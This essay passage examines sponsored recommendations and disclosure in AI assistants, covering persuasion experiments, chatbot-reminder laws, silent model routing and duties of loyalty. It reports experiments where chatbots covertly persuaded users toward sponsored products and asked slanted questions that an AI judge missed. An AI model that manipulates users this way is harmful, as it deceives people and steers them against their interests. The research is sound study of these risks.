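Before participants learned which books were sponsored, similar shares of all five groups kept their book instead of taking $1. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had really convinced people, since those who had merely given in would have taken the dollar. That conviction can't have been strong, because more than 60% of every group preferred $1 to a book that cost at least $2.99. The result is also limited evidence about harm, because sponsorship was random, so the chatbot often steered people from one suitable novel to another. Steering people to a payday lender that pays for referrals could harm them more, since the lender may charge far more than the alternatives.

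After participants learned the truth, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, by 3 points with chat placement and by a non-significant 1 point with search. In the open persuasion group, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book switched to cash, and five people switched the other way. The fall was just as large in the labelled group, although its members had already seen which books were sponsored. They evidently learned something from the explanation afterwards that they had not learned from the label, perhaps that the chatbot had been trying to influence them throughout the conversation.

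### Hidden persuasion and separate ads

Concealed persuasion was 20.5 points less effective than open persuasion. To avoid notice, the models praised sponsored books less lavishly and described the others more fairly. An operator that hides its steering therefore loses some of the benefit, though concealed persuasion still swayed considerably more people than placement did.

Labelled persuasion also swayed more people than concealed persuasion, by 14.8 points. An operator could therefore obey a labelling rule, promote its sponsors as hard as it likes and win more sales than a rival that steers people secretly. To discourage this, a rule would have to limit the persuasion as well as require a label.

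ChatGPT's current ads appear outside the answer, so none of the persuasion groups resembles them. Chat placement is closer, because the model described every book neutrally and only the order favoured sponsors. Chat placement raised sponsored choices by 4.4 points over search, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is imperfect because the sponsored books were unlabelled and came first, while ChatGPT's ads are labelled and come last. Still, the result suggests that the large effects in this experiment would occur in ChatGPT only if sponsors could influence the answer itself.

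### Noticing ads and liking them

Ads can also appear inside an answer without a hard sell. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that guessed users' interests from their messages and worked a relevant product into its replies. They divided 179 participants among a version without ads, one with unlabelled ads and one with ads and a disclosure in the corner of the screen. Even with the disclosure, 49% noticed no ads. Many noticed products in the replies but didn't think of them as advertising.

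Participants rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads. When the ads were disclosed, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. But the prize-draw experiment shows that people can distrust advice and still follow it.

Very few participants clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about its ads instead. Tang and colleagues suggest letting people ask about ads and change their privacy settings within the conversation. The chatbot would then need accurate information about the ads, which ChatGPT lacked when a reporter asked why no ads had appeared.

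Labels also affect where people want ads to go. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 258 conversations and placed an ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared these versions in pairs, with and without a "Sponsored" label. The study converted their choices into preference scores that add up to 1 across the four positions, so a position of average popularity would score 0.25.

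When ads were unlabelled, people preferred an ad late in the answer (which scored 0.35) to one after the answer (0.28). When ads were labelled, they preferred the one after the answer (0.36) to the one late in it (0.25). A labelled ad after the answer also scored highest when people said which ad they would be more likely to click. If people click as they say they would, labelling may give operators a commercial reason to keep ads out of the answer.

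These scores measure what people like, which can differ from what protects them. An unlabelled ad in the text may read smoothly because readers don't recognise it as an ad.

### Steering through questions

An assistant can influence a choice through the questions it asks before it recommends anything. Suppose it asks the tenant, "Which matters more to you, getting the money quickly or applying online?" If the tenant answers "quickly", a payday loan looks like the obvious choice, even though the tenant may care far more about cost, which the assistant never asked about.

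In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. Each shopper had fixed, hidden preferences over three features of two products, and answered one question honestly. A separate model then used the catalogue and the answer to recommend a product, without knowing which product had a sponsor. In one example, a shopper says that comfort matters more than battery life, so the model recommends the more comfortable headphones. That is the right choice if comfort matters most to the shopper, but the wrong one if the third feature, which the question left out, matters even more.

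Li compared three kinds of instruction in 40 cases. When the questioner had neutral instructions, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the questioner that the platform benefited from the sponsored product, but that it should remain helpful, made no difference. When the questioner was told to ask about the sponsor's strong point and leave out the rival's, the figure rose to 70%. This last instruction left the shopper worse off than the neutral one in 12 cases and better off in none.

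The shoppers and their preferences were artificial, and only an explicit instruction to ask slanted questions had any effect. The test shows that such steering is possible, but not that any company does it. Steering of this kind would be hard to detect from the final answer alone. An AI judge examined 20 of the slanted conversations and found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said, although five were clearly poor choices for that shopper. The judge detected the problem when it assessed whether the question had covered the important trade-off.

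A label on the recommended product wouldn't reveal such steering either. The operator could truthfully say that the model making the recommendation didn't know who the sponsor was. Telling the tenant which features the assistant hadn't asked about would be more useful, and so would asking about cost.

### Which disclosures have support?

There is little evidence that a chatbot protects users by giving a general warning that some recommendations are sponsored, or by labeling a product as sponsored while actively promoting it. Users may still need this information to give informed consent, but an operator shouldn't treat the label as permission to promote products more aggressively.

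The case for labelling ads that appear outside the answer is better, though much of the protection probably comes from keeping sponsors out of the answer. The label helps people tell the ads from the answer. Clients in the prize-draw experiments resisted bad advice more easily when someone other than the adviser revealed the conflict of interest, so the app should probably display the label rather than leave the assistant to mention the payment.

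Disclosure combined with an independent comparison is also promising. The second-opinion experiments support it, as does the replication by Maier and colleagues, in which asking for a neutral comparison nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. This evidence is indirect, because people gave the second opinions and the researchers supplied the comparison prompts. With this approach, the tenant would see the payday loan and the credit union's loan side by side, with the total cost of each and a note of which lender pays the operator.

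The strongest evidence is for disclosure that leads advisers to refuse the conflict of interest. That evidence comes from individuals playing for a few dollars, and embarrassment may be less of a deterrent to a company with millions in referral fees at stake. Still, voluntary disclosure worked in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments when clients could see that an adviser had chosen not to disclose. A regulator could achieve something similar by requiring every assistant that recommends loans to state whether lenders pay its operator.

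## When does disclosure harm vulnerable people?

A sponsorship label usually does no harm to people who ignore it, but some other disclosures might. Repeatedly reminding a lonely man that his companion is a machine could make him lonelier, and telling someone in a panic that a chatbot's advice may be wrong could stop them from acting on it. In cases like these, an operator can't easily both be open with users and protect them.

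### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Several American states require operators to tell people that a companion chatbot isn't human. California and Washington define the term broadly, as a system that gives human-like replies and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can therefore qualify, while a bot that only handles customer service generally doesn't.

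New York's rule, in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), covers users of all ages. California's first law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires repeated reminders only for minors. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) will require hourly reminders for minors. In September 2026 California enacted another law, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). According to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026), that law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT.

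| Law | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York, since November 2025 | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | The same |
| California's SB 243, since January 2026 | Only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | A notice that it is AI, and a reminder every three hours that also suggests a break |
| Washington, from January 2027 | At the start and every three hours | At the start and every hour |
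| California's SB 1119, from July 2027 | As under SB 243 | Periodically in long conversations, in language suited to a child |

SB 1119 also limits children to one hour per session and two hours per day unless a parent changes the settings, so a three-hour reminder would rarely appear. The bill deletes SB 243's reminder for minors, and because California laws normally take effect on 1 January, that reminder may lapse six months before the new one begins.

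The argument for reminders applies even to users who know they are talking to an AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores says that these users still start to treat it as human. He thinks a reminder interrupts this process before they become attached.

UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companions aren't human, and that this knowledge doesn't prevent strong attachments. It may even encourage them, because people confide more readily in something that won't judge or tease them, and confiding makes them feel closer to it.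 Reminders could also cause distress, since some users take comfort from a chatbot while feeling sad that it isn't human. At worst, they warn, a reminder could lead someone to consider suicide as a way of joining the chatbot in its own reality.

Evidence supports parts of this argument. Several studies have found that users who are attached to a chatbot know it is a machine. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) reports the same from more than a year of research at the institute Data & Society. Decades of research also link sharing intimate details with emotional attachment. But these findings don't measure the effect of a reminder. Someone who confides in a chatbot because it can't gossip is already thinking of it as a machine, so a reminder may not make them confide more. If a user is sad that the chatbot is a machine, it is still unclear whether a reminder would deepen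 that sadness or perhaps prompt them to ring a friend. A doctoral student quoted in The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026) said reminders would make him "really feel miserable", but he was imagining their effect.

The warning about suicide has the least support. Campos-Castillo cites the final message of one young person who wanted to join a chatbot. In *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), she also mentions two teenagers who talked regularly with chatbots and had written "I will shift" in their notebooks. The phrase comes from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. She says it's unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether outside stress explains both.

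Bores's claim is an inference too, and Campos-Castillo says there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment. A trial could compare users who receive reminders with users who don't, but rare harms would be hard to detect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, so a trial of 1,000 typical users would include one or two such people in a given week.

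The legal scholar Glenn Cohen and Julian De Freitas, who studies how consumers use AI, support mandatory disclosure in health apps. The case is stronger there because users may believe clinicians are behind a health service. De Freitas and Cohen (2024), in *The health risks of generative AI-based wellness apps*, point out that people bring mental health problems and even crises to apps that health regulators mostly don't review. Those apps sometimes respond in ways that increase the risk of harm. A user who doesn't know this may delay seeking better help.

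Such a user needs to hear more than "I am not human." They can know that they are talking to a machine and still overestimate its ability as a therapist, a mistake that *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* calls therapeutic misconception. Saying that no clinician is reading and that the app can't send an ambulance would help more. Oduro can likewise report that users aren't confused and still recommend disclosures during emotionally heavy exchanges, because she wants those disclosures to cover the system's limitations, risks to mental health and signs of dependence.

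Laestadius, by contrast, wants research on when operators should pause reminders, and expects reminders to do more harm when a lonely person has come for support. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, suggest considering the opposite schedule, with periodic reminders only in emotional or intimate conversations. Nobody has enough evidence to choose between these schedules. According to a theory discussed in *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, people depend more on a source of companionship when they have fewer alternatives. A reminder alone doesn't give an isolated user another person to talk to, so a notice could also suggest calling a relative, which might.

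Users can also stop noticing a disclosure. Subramanian (2026), in *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety*, recalls the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to a chatbot on the site Character.AI. According to his mother's lawsuit, the site displayed a notice in small text that everything its characters said was made up.

The objections to reminders don't apply to a rule against lying. Washington also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human, including when users ask whether they are. Someone who sincerely asks wants to know, and a false answer could lead them to make plans around a person who doesn't exist.

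### Labels for people who can't use them

Many children don't recognise advertising even when it carries a label. In a 2015 survey, the British communications regulator Ofcom showed children a page of Google results on which an orange box with the word "Ad" marked the paid links. Only 16% of search users aged 8 to 11, and 31% of those aged 12 to 15, identified those links as advertising.

Recognising an ad is also easier than understanding it. Rozendaal, Buijzen and Valkenburg (2010), in *Comparing Children's and Adults' Cognitive Advertising Competences in the Netherlands*, found that most children could recognise television advertising as well as adults by the age of nine or ten. At 12, they still understood advertisers' intent to sell and persuade less well than adults did. Rozendaal and other colleagues later argued that even children who understand this intent often don't apply what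 they know, because they would have to stop and think while the ad was entertaining them. Children may find it even harder to see that a friendly chatbot is trying to sell them something when it recommends a game during a chat.

California's legislators considered keeping such ads away from children. *SB 1119* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a June version of the bill that required measures to stop chatbots from "facilitating product advertisements during chats". The final law allows age-appropriate ads based on a child's age, approximate location, device and any interest in goods the child expresses during the session. The operator must label the ads clearly and can't use this information to build a profile of the child.

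The law limits advertising within the conversation but exempts recommendations that the user explicitly requests. A ten-year-old who asks which game to buy has requested a recommendation. The separate labelling rule covers any advertising "displayed" to a child, but it's unclear whether this includes a paid recommendation in the chatbot's own words, where a child is least likely to suspect a sponsor.

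Labels for children still have some value. A 16-year-old may understand one, and a parent sitting with a younger child can use it. Researchers also need labels to count how many ads children see. But an operator can't reasonably claim to have protected an eight-year-old with a warning the child doesn't understand, and an ad that would be unfair without the label is still unfair to that child.

Adults in a crisis may understand a label but have little attention to spare. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013) asked shoppers in New Jersey to think about how they would pay for a car repair. When the repair cost $1,500, poorer shoppers did worse than richer ones on tests of reasoning and self-control. When it cost $150, the two groups did about equally well. The tenant's situation is similar. However, researchers who later repeated a set of experiments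 on scarcity reproduced only a minority of the results, and none of these experiments tested sponsorship labels.

Leaving out the label would still be worse, since the tenant would lose a reason to look elsewhere. But an operator shouldn't treat the label as proof that a tenant in this state made an informed choice.

### Protection without an announcement

In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different model. OpenAI said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, applied its safety guidelines more consistently.

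Later that month, paying users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that ChatGPT was switching to other models for some of their messages without telling them. They complained that they had paid for a choice of model and that OpenAI was treating adults like children. Some said that harmless emotional remarks had caused the switch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that OpenAI was testing a safety system that changed models temporarily, one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

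If a chatbot announces during a conversation, "We have moved you to a safer model because you seem to be at risk," someone who has just confided in it might feel rejected and might hide their distress next time. The announcement would also be wrong about many people. Suppose 150 of every 100,000 users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector flags 90% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag 135 people who show such signs and about 1,000 who don't.

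The same figures support the users' complaint, because nearly nine in ten of the switches would be mistakes, and people who don't know about a switch can't contest it. Those attached to GPT-4o's manner might also find the change in tone more painful without an explanation, and wonder what they had said wrong. An operator that can switch models without telling users could also do so for other reasons, such as to save money.

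OpenAI's answer is only a partial solution. The company published the policy, but most users don't read company announcements, and only someone who already suspects a switch will think to ask about it. OpenAI could display the model's name beside each reply without giving a reason. This would let users notice the change without being told that it reflects a judgment about their mental health, although regular users would soon learn what the change meant.

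SB 1119 requires more openness about a more intrusive measure, alerting parents. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it may alert the parent linked to the child's account, but it must then tell the child. It must also warn children with linked accounts beforehand that such alerts are possible. Some children will hold back as a result. The legislature evidently preferred that to letting them discover afterwards that the operator had passed on what they said.

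### Doubt in an emergency

An assistant that doesn't know the local eviction rules should tell a tenant so, but the tenant may have asked because they can't bear not knowing. Uncertainty can be more stressful than bad news. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, de Berker and colleagues (2016) had 45 volunteers guess whether a snake was hiding under a rock on a screen, with a painful electric shock each time there was. Their stress peaked when the chance of a snake was 50% and was lower when a shock was certain.

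The tenant, however, is already uncertain before the assistant says anything. False reassurance might calm them until Friday, but they could then miss a court date or a chance to apply for rent relief. The experiment is therefore a reason for the assistant to reduce the tenant's uncertainty, for example by asking where they live and looking up the rule.

How the assistant expresses doubt matters too. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that a numerical range lowered people's trust in a figure only slightly, while a vague verbal warning lowered it more. The participants were reading about subjects such as unemployment and weren't in acute distress. Still, "usually between three and fourteen days" would probably help the tenant more than "this may not be accurate".

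In an overdose, a long account of what the assistant doesn't know could delay the call for an ambulance. The assistant can instead admit its doubt briefly and give it as the reason to call: "I can't tell whether that amount is dangerous, so call emergency services now."

Some people may interpret an AI system's truthful statement of doubt in a way its designers didn't expect. *The Problem of Atypicality* (2025) argues that outputs most people would interpret without difficulty may mean something else to some psychiatric patients. The man who believes there is a device in his wall might hear the literally true reply "I can't rule that out" as confirmation. "I have no evidence of that" would be safer. The paper concludes that technical fixes can't remove this problem entirely, and proposes certifying AI systems for particular contexts of use.

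### Withholding the truth for someone's good

Under the legal doctrine of therapeutic privilege, a doctor may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. An American appeals court accepted this exception in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), for instance where a patient would become too distraught to make a rational decision. The court also held that a doctor can't withhold information just because the patient might refuse a treatment the doctor thinks they need, a limit that matters for commercial advice.

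Critics doubt that doctors can judge such cases well. The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Lying* (1978) that bad news harms patients less often than doctors suppose, and that concealment also does harm, such as leaving dying people unable to plan. A doctor who withholds a fact rarely finds out whether the patient could have coped with it. The American Medical Association's ethics code now rejects withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in emergencies. Doctors may ask how much a patient wants to know, and may postpone some information if they monitor the patient and disclose it later.

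An AI assistant has a weaker claim to this privilege because it may know the user only from a few typed sentences, can't see how they take the news, and may never get another chance to tell them. Its operator may also profit from its silence. But the assistant can easily ask what someone wants to know. It could ask the tenant, for example, whether they want the next step first or the full picture.

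The philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned the value of transparency on other grounds in her 2002 Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*. She argued that transparency reduces secrecy, but that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. An institution can publish a great deal and still mislead people, and it may write more evasively if it knows that everything will become public. People can place their trust well only if they can check what others tell them. By this standard, six pages about an operator's business partners would help the tenant less than two sentences, one naming the lender that pays and the other giving the credit union's charge, which the tenant can look up.

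Stephen John argues in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) that openness can mislead people who have false expectations about how experts work. In 2009 hackers released emails by climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. The emails didn't match the popular picture of how scientists behave, and many readers took them as signs of fraud, though later inquiries found none.

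A user who expects good advisers to be certain could make the same mistake about an assistant that admits doubt. Early users of AVA-AI did something similar when they took its refusals as a sign of incompetence. John's argument doesn't extend to the referral fee, though. A tenant who becomes suspicious after learning about the fee isn't misled, because the fee makes the recommendation weaker evidence. When an expectation is false, an operator can often correct it instead of hiding the fact. For example, an assistant might explain that it is unsure because the rule differs from city to city.

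### Four ways out

Changing the timing or wording is the mildest remedy, and it often works for statements of doubt. The assistant could tell the tenant: "A landlord generally needs a court order to evict you. The notice period depends on where you live, so call the local court or a tenants' helpline today." A disclosure can wait while the tenant calms down, but it must come before the decision it affects. The assistant must therefore disclose the referral fee beside the loan offer, before the tenant signs. A reminder that the assistant isn't human has no such deadline if the user already knows, so an operator with no fixed schedule could leave it until a painful conversation has ended. Operators in New York, however, must interrupt with the reminder after three hours, whatever the user is talking about.

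Another possibility is to inform someone better able to use the information. For a child, that could be a parent, but SB 1119 rules out an alert that would risk serious harm to the child, because a parent may be part of the danger. A tenant is an adult with no guardian, and telling their family about the debt would violate their privacy.

A regulator could examine things that users can't, such as how often silent routing flags the wrong people and whether the operator also uses it to save money. California's new audits are a limited start. They cover only child safety, companies that already offer chatbots have until 2029 to complete the first one, and the public will see only a high-level summary. Regulators can also require a lender or operator to report referral fees, which might improve the market over time but won't help someone who has to choose a loan now.

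Putting protection before disclosure makes sense when someone's life is in danger and the missing fact wouldn't change what they should do. Someone who has taken an overdose needs the number for an ambulance before any explanation of the assistant's business model. But a general rule that put protection first would be easy to abuse, because the operator would decide which facts were too upsetting to mention. Under a test adapted from the limit in *Canterbury v. Spence*, an operator shouldn't withhold a fact because the user might refuse the product if they knew it. An operator that didn't mention a fee because the tenant was already anxious would fail this test.

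The last remedy is to remove the commercial interest. If the operator takes no money from lenders for recommending loans, the assistant has no sponsor to favour and the tenant doesn't need a label. This also suits children, who can't use labels well. But operators would lose revenue that may help pay for free access, and poorer users would suffer most if the free service got worse. An operator could limit the loss by refusing payment only where bad advice does serious damage, as with loans, medicines and gambling.

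It would cost the operator even less to refuse payment only when the user is vulnerable, but then the operator has to recognise vulnerability. OpenAI's rule against ads in conversations that reveal serious financial hardship depends on such a judgement, and can miss a tenant who asks only where to borrow $400. To identify that tenant, the system would have to infer hardship from weaker evidence, and perhaps from past conversations. An operator that excludes paid loan recommendations for everyone doesn't need to work out who is vulnerable.

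Removing the fee therefore resolves the conflict over sponsorship in the tenant's case, but the assistant would still be a machine and could be wrong about local law. Careful wording resolves most of the conflict over doubt, but it can't help a tenant who wants a promise that they will keep their home, because no honest adviser could give one.

Two conflicts are harder to settle. If the tenant has nobody else and talks to the assistant every night, a reminder that it isn't human might protect them from depending on it or make them feel more alone, and the evidence doesn't yet show which is more likely. If the tenant writes something that sounds suicidal, the operator has to either switch models without saying so or tell a frightened person that it has judged them to be at risk. Publishing the policy in advance and naming the model beside each reply would make it more acceptable to switch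 without an explanation, but the tenant still wouldn't know at the time why the assistant had begun to answer differently.

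## Who must meet the requirements, the AI system or the people behind it?

Only people can compensate the tenant, turn down a lender's money or publish a list of the companies that pay an AI assistant's operator. Anyone who trusts the assistant is therefore also trusting the people who build, fund and check it.

### Two objects of trust

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that users trust both an assistant and its developer, and can be wrong about either in two ways. They can overestimate its competence, or they can overestimate its alignment, which here means how well it fits the user's values and interests. An assistant deserves trust only if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with its user. That in turn requires a developer with the skill, motives and commitments to make such an assistant. Any of the four conditions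 could fail in the tenant's case:

| | Competence fails | Alignment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It quotes a $60 charge on a loan that costs $160 | It quotes the right charge but steers the tenant to the lender that pays |
| Developer | It doesn't know how to test answers about housing law | It rewards the assistant in training for completed loan applications |

An assistant can be misaligned by accident. If a developer trains a medical assistant on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their symptoms, it may give persuasive but dangerous advice that the developer never wanted. In another of Manzini and colleagues' examples, a user thinks of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit them, but the developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay. That assistant works as intended, so better engineering won't help until the developer changes its own aims.

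Manzini and colleagues accept that AI systems have no motives and can't truly betray anyone. They still speak of trusting these systems, because complex systems behave unpredictably and trust always involves uncertainty. This is a weak reason, since people are also uncertain about old cars and weather forecasts but only rely on them, without trusting them in the fuller sense. Manzini and colleagues argue more convincingly that users can reasonably feel betrayed by developers, who do have motives and make promises.

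Sometimes people don't need to trust anyone's motives. A patient at an unfamiliar hospital knows nothing about the doctor's character, but can count on licensing, professional rules and the law. Some philosophers call this confidence, or "assured reliance". On this view, people should depend on such assurances rather than trust when the other side may have competing interests. This applies to the tenant, whose interests may compete with the operator's.

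Manzini and colleagues want evidence from three levels:

- **Design:** developers test how people actually use the assistant and keep monitoring it after release.
- **Company practice:** developers publish their principles and give testing to staff who are independent of those building the product.
- **Outside governance:** regulators, auditors and standards bodies check the company's work, and users have a way to seek redress.

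Each level makes up for weaknesses in the one before. Good design isn't enough, because developers can't foresee every use of an assistant. Company practice isn't enough either, because profit may conflict with users' interests. A company can also gain a good reputation by signing principles and lose little by breaking them.

Company claims are more useful when they are precise enough for someone to prove them false. For example, "Payments never affect our recommendations" is hard to test, but an auditor could test the claim that, over 10,000 conversations, the AI system recommended a lender first no more often after the lender began paying than before.

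### Good conduct and the institutions around it

Three of the same researchers contributed to a later paper, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which requires more of the AI system itself. It calls for three properties in AI systems that pursue knowledge without constant supervision and influence what people believe.

The first requirement is competence in each subject, including the ability to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. The system also has to stay competent as the world changes. If it learns there is a new pope, for example, it should revise its beliefs about the Catholic Church that depend on who the pope is.

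The second is falsifiability. A system should present its conclusions so that others can challenge them, by giving its sources, explaining how it weighed conflicting evidence and stating when the conclusion would no longer hold. An assistant could tell the tenant, "This is the cheapest of the three loans I compared, unless a credit union near you charges less than $60." Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's account of its reasoning may be a rationalisation. Even then, the tenant can check the claim by ringing the credit union.

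The third property is epistemically virtuous behaviour, such as being truthful, humble about what one knows and willing to revise one's beliefs. A system can have this property without having a conscience, because Marchal and colleagues require only that it reliably behave this way.

They add that institutions also help make an expert trustworthy. Scientists are credible partly because their work is peer reviewed and dishonesty can end their careers. For AI, Marchal and colleagues propose secure digital credentials that could identify a system's owner and model version, public records of significant updates, and a way to retract false outputs. They concede that credentials can show who produced something without showing that it is true. The scheme would also have large gaps if major developers refused to take part.

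The referral fee clearly violates Manzini and colleagues' alignment condition, because the developer or operator is serving someone other than the user. The three properties in Marchal and colleagues' later paper don't rule out the fee, and neither do Löschke's criteria for credible advice, because an accurate and humble assistant can still leave out lenders that don't pay. Marchal and colleagues also require alignment, but with people's goals for knowledge, such as learning to think for themselves. They discuss money mainly as a pressure on developers whose income depends on retaining users.

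They also suggest that an AI system could help laypeople by checking a professional's advice for conflicts of interest. The tenant could ask a second assistant to examine the first one's recommendation, but this would help only if the same lenders weren't paying both operators.

### Can everyone be responsible and nobody answerable?

Spreading responsibility across developers, operators and institutions makes it easier for each to blame the others. Suppose the tenant takes a ruinous loan. The company that trained the model may not have foreseen its use to sell loans, the operator may have no access to the model's inner workings, and the lender only paid for referrals. Manzini and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and leave open who should be liable.

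A law could make one party answer to the user first and let that party recover its losses from the others, so that the user doesn't have to work out how the companies divided responsibility. In many countries, someone who buys a faulty kettle can return it to the shop without finding out which factory made the broken part. For the tenant, the obvious party is the operator, which signed the contract with the lender and wrote the assistant's instructions.

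This arrangement burdens small operators, which may not be able to test a model thoroughly or pay for the harm it does. They would need test results from the model's developer, and could insist on them before buying access. The arrangement also works only for harm that someone can trace to a particular service. No single operator causes the effects of AI on employment, for example, so governments have to deal with those directly.

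### Paying for an assistant without advertising

An operator can also limit its conflicts of interest instead of disclosing them. On 4 February 2026, five days before ads first appeared in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* to keep its assistant free of ads. It ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, advertisers' influence on answers and product placements that users didn't ask for. The company earns revenue from subscriptions and business contracts.

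Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can explore stress, habits and other causes, while one with ads also has a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward a company for keeping people in the conversation, though the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also expects advertising to spread once a company has built revenue targets around it. Anthropic was contrasting its product with a rival's, so it had a commercial interest in making this argument, but the argument doesn't depend on the company's motives.

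A company that sells subscriptions wants users to renew, but it has no reason to prolong a conversation for its own sake. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each reply costs the company 2 cents. After 300 replies the company keeps $14, and after 1,000 it keeps nothing. An operator with the same costs that earns 3 cents from ads on each reply makes $3 after 300 replies and $10 after 1,000. Flattery could help a subscription company get renewals, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a flattering model. Companies that charge customers by the amount of text a model processes gain from longer answers.

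Anthropic goes too far when it says that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". TheWrap's *Anthropic Co-Founder Thanks Pope for Raising Alarm on AI* reports co-founder Chris Olah's more candid view that every AI lab, including Anthropic, has incentives that can "conflict with doing the right thing".

The promise has other limits. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases from start to finish when users ask, and hasn't explicitly ruled out taking a fee from the seller. Anthropic can also withdraw the promise, though it says it will explain its reasons if it ever needs to revisit the policy. And the promise covers only Anthropic's own product, so other companies can build services on Claude and give it sponsors, as Wu and colleagues did in their experiments.

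For people who can't afford a subscription, Anthropic offers a free version of Claude and says it may introduce cheaper plans or regional prices. If the free version is too limited, a tenant with no money may end up using an assistant with ads anyway.

### Separating advertising from answers

A company that carries ads can keep them out of its AI system's answers, as OpenAI says it does in ChatGPT. Newspapers have long tried to keep advertising staff away from editorial decisions for a similar reason. Separating ads from answers removes the most direct way for a sponsor to influence advice, but the company still earns more when people see more ads.

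Advertising can also affect answers when the ad system and the assistant never exchange data. Suppose a company tests two versions of its model. Version A earns $1.00 in ad revenue per 100 conversations, and version B earns $1.10 because it ends more replies with a question, which keeps people talking. If managers choose B for its revenue, advertising has changed how the assistant behaves, even though no advertiser altered the model. A version that often recommended free rent relief might also be rejected for earning less, because users who followed the advice would have less reason to click on a loan ad.

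Separation therefore works only if it also covers the decisions people make about training and releasing models. The staff who make those decisions shouldn't see advertising revenue for each version or receive bonuses based on it. An auditor with access to the company's records could check this, but users can't tell from where an ad appears on the screen.

### A duty of loyalty

A law could go further and require an assistant's operator to act in the user's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. Nyrup's view that an adviser's role brings an adviser's obligations supports such a duty but does not specify how strict it should be.

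Existing duties of loyalty differ widely in which conflicts of interest they allow. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a client can consent to some of a lawyer's conflicts but not to others, such as the lawyer representing both sides in the same lawsuit. American investment advisers also owe clients loyalty, but the Securities and Exchange Commission lets them keep many conflicts if they disclose them fully and the client gives informed consent. A duty of that kind could give the tenant little more than another disclosure label. Britain is stricter, and since the end of 2012 has barred financial advisers from taking commission on new investment advice to ordinary customers.

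A duty of loyalty can also provide a remedy when the user has lost no money and ordinary compensation doesn't apply. If the assistant recommends the cheapest loan in town but conceals its referral fee, the tenant has no financial loss, but courts can still order a disloyal adviser to hand over a secret profit. That removes the reward for concealment if someone discovers the fee and brings a case. Few tenants would sue over $120, so a regulator would probably have to do it.

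The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed duties of this sort for online companies that hold personal data. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. A law could specify that the duty to users takes priority, since shareholders' interests don't excuse a company from obeying the law. Khan and Pozen's broader doubt is harder to answer. If a company's profits depend on advertising that works against users, a duty mild enough for the company to accept may change little.

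Even strict loyalty rules leave some commercial pressure. A lawyer who charges by the hour gains from a longer case, and a financial adviser who charges a percentage of a client's investments gains when the client invests spare cash instead of paying off a mortgage. The operator of an AI assistant would still want subscribers to feel they couldn't manage without it.

### Outside evaluators

Users can't check most of these arrangements, so they depend on someone who can. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. One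 of its criteria for independence is that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

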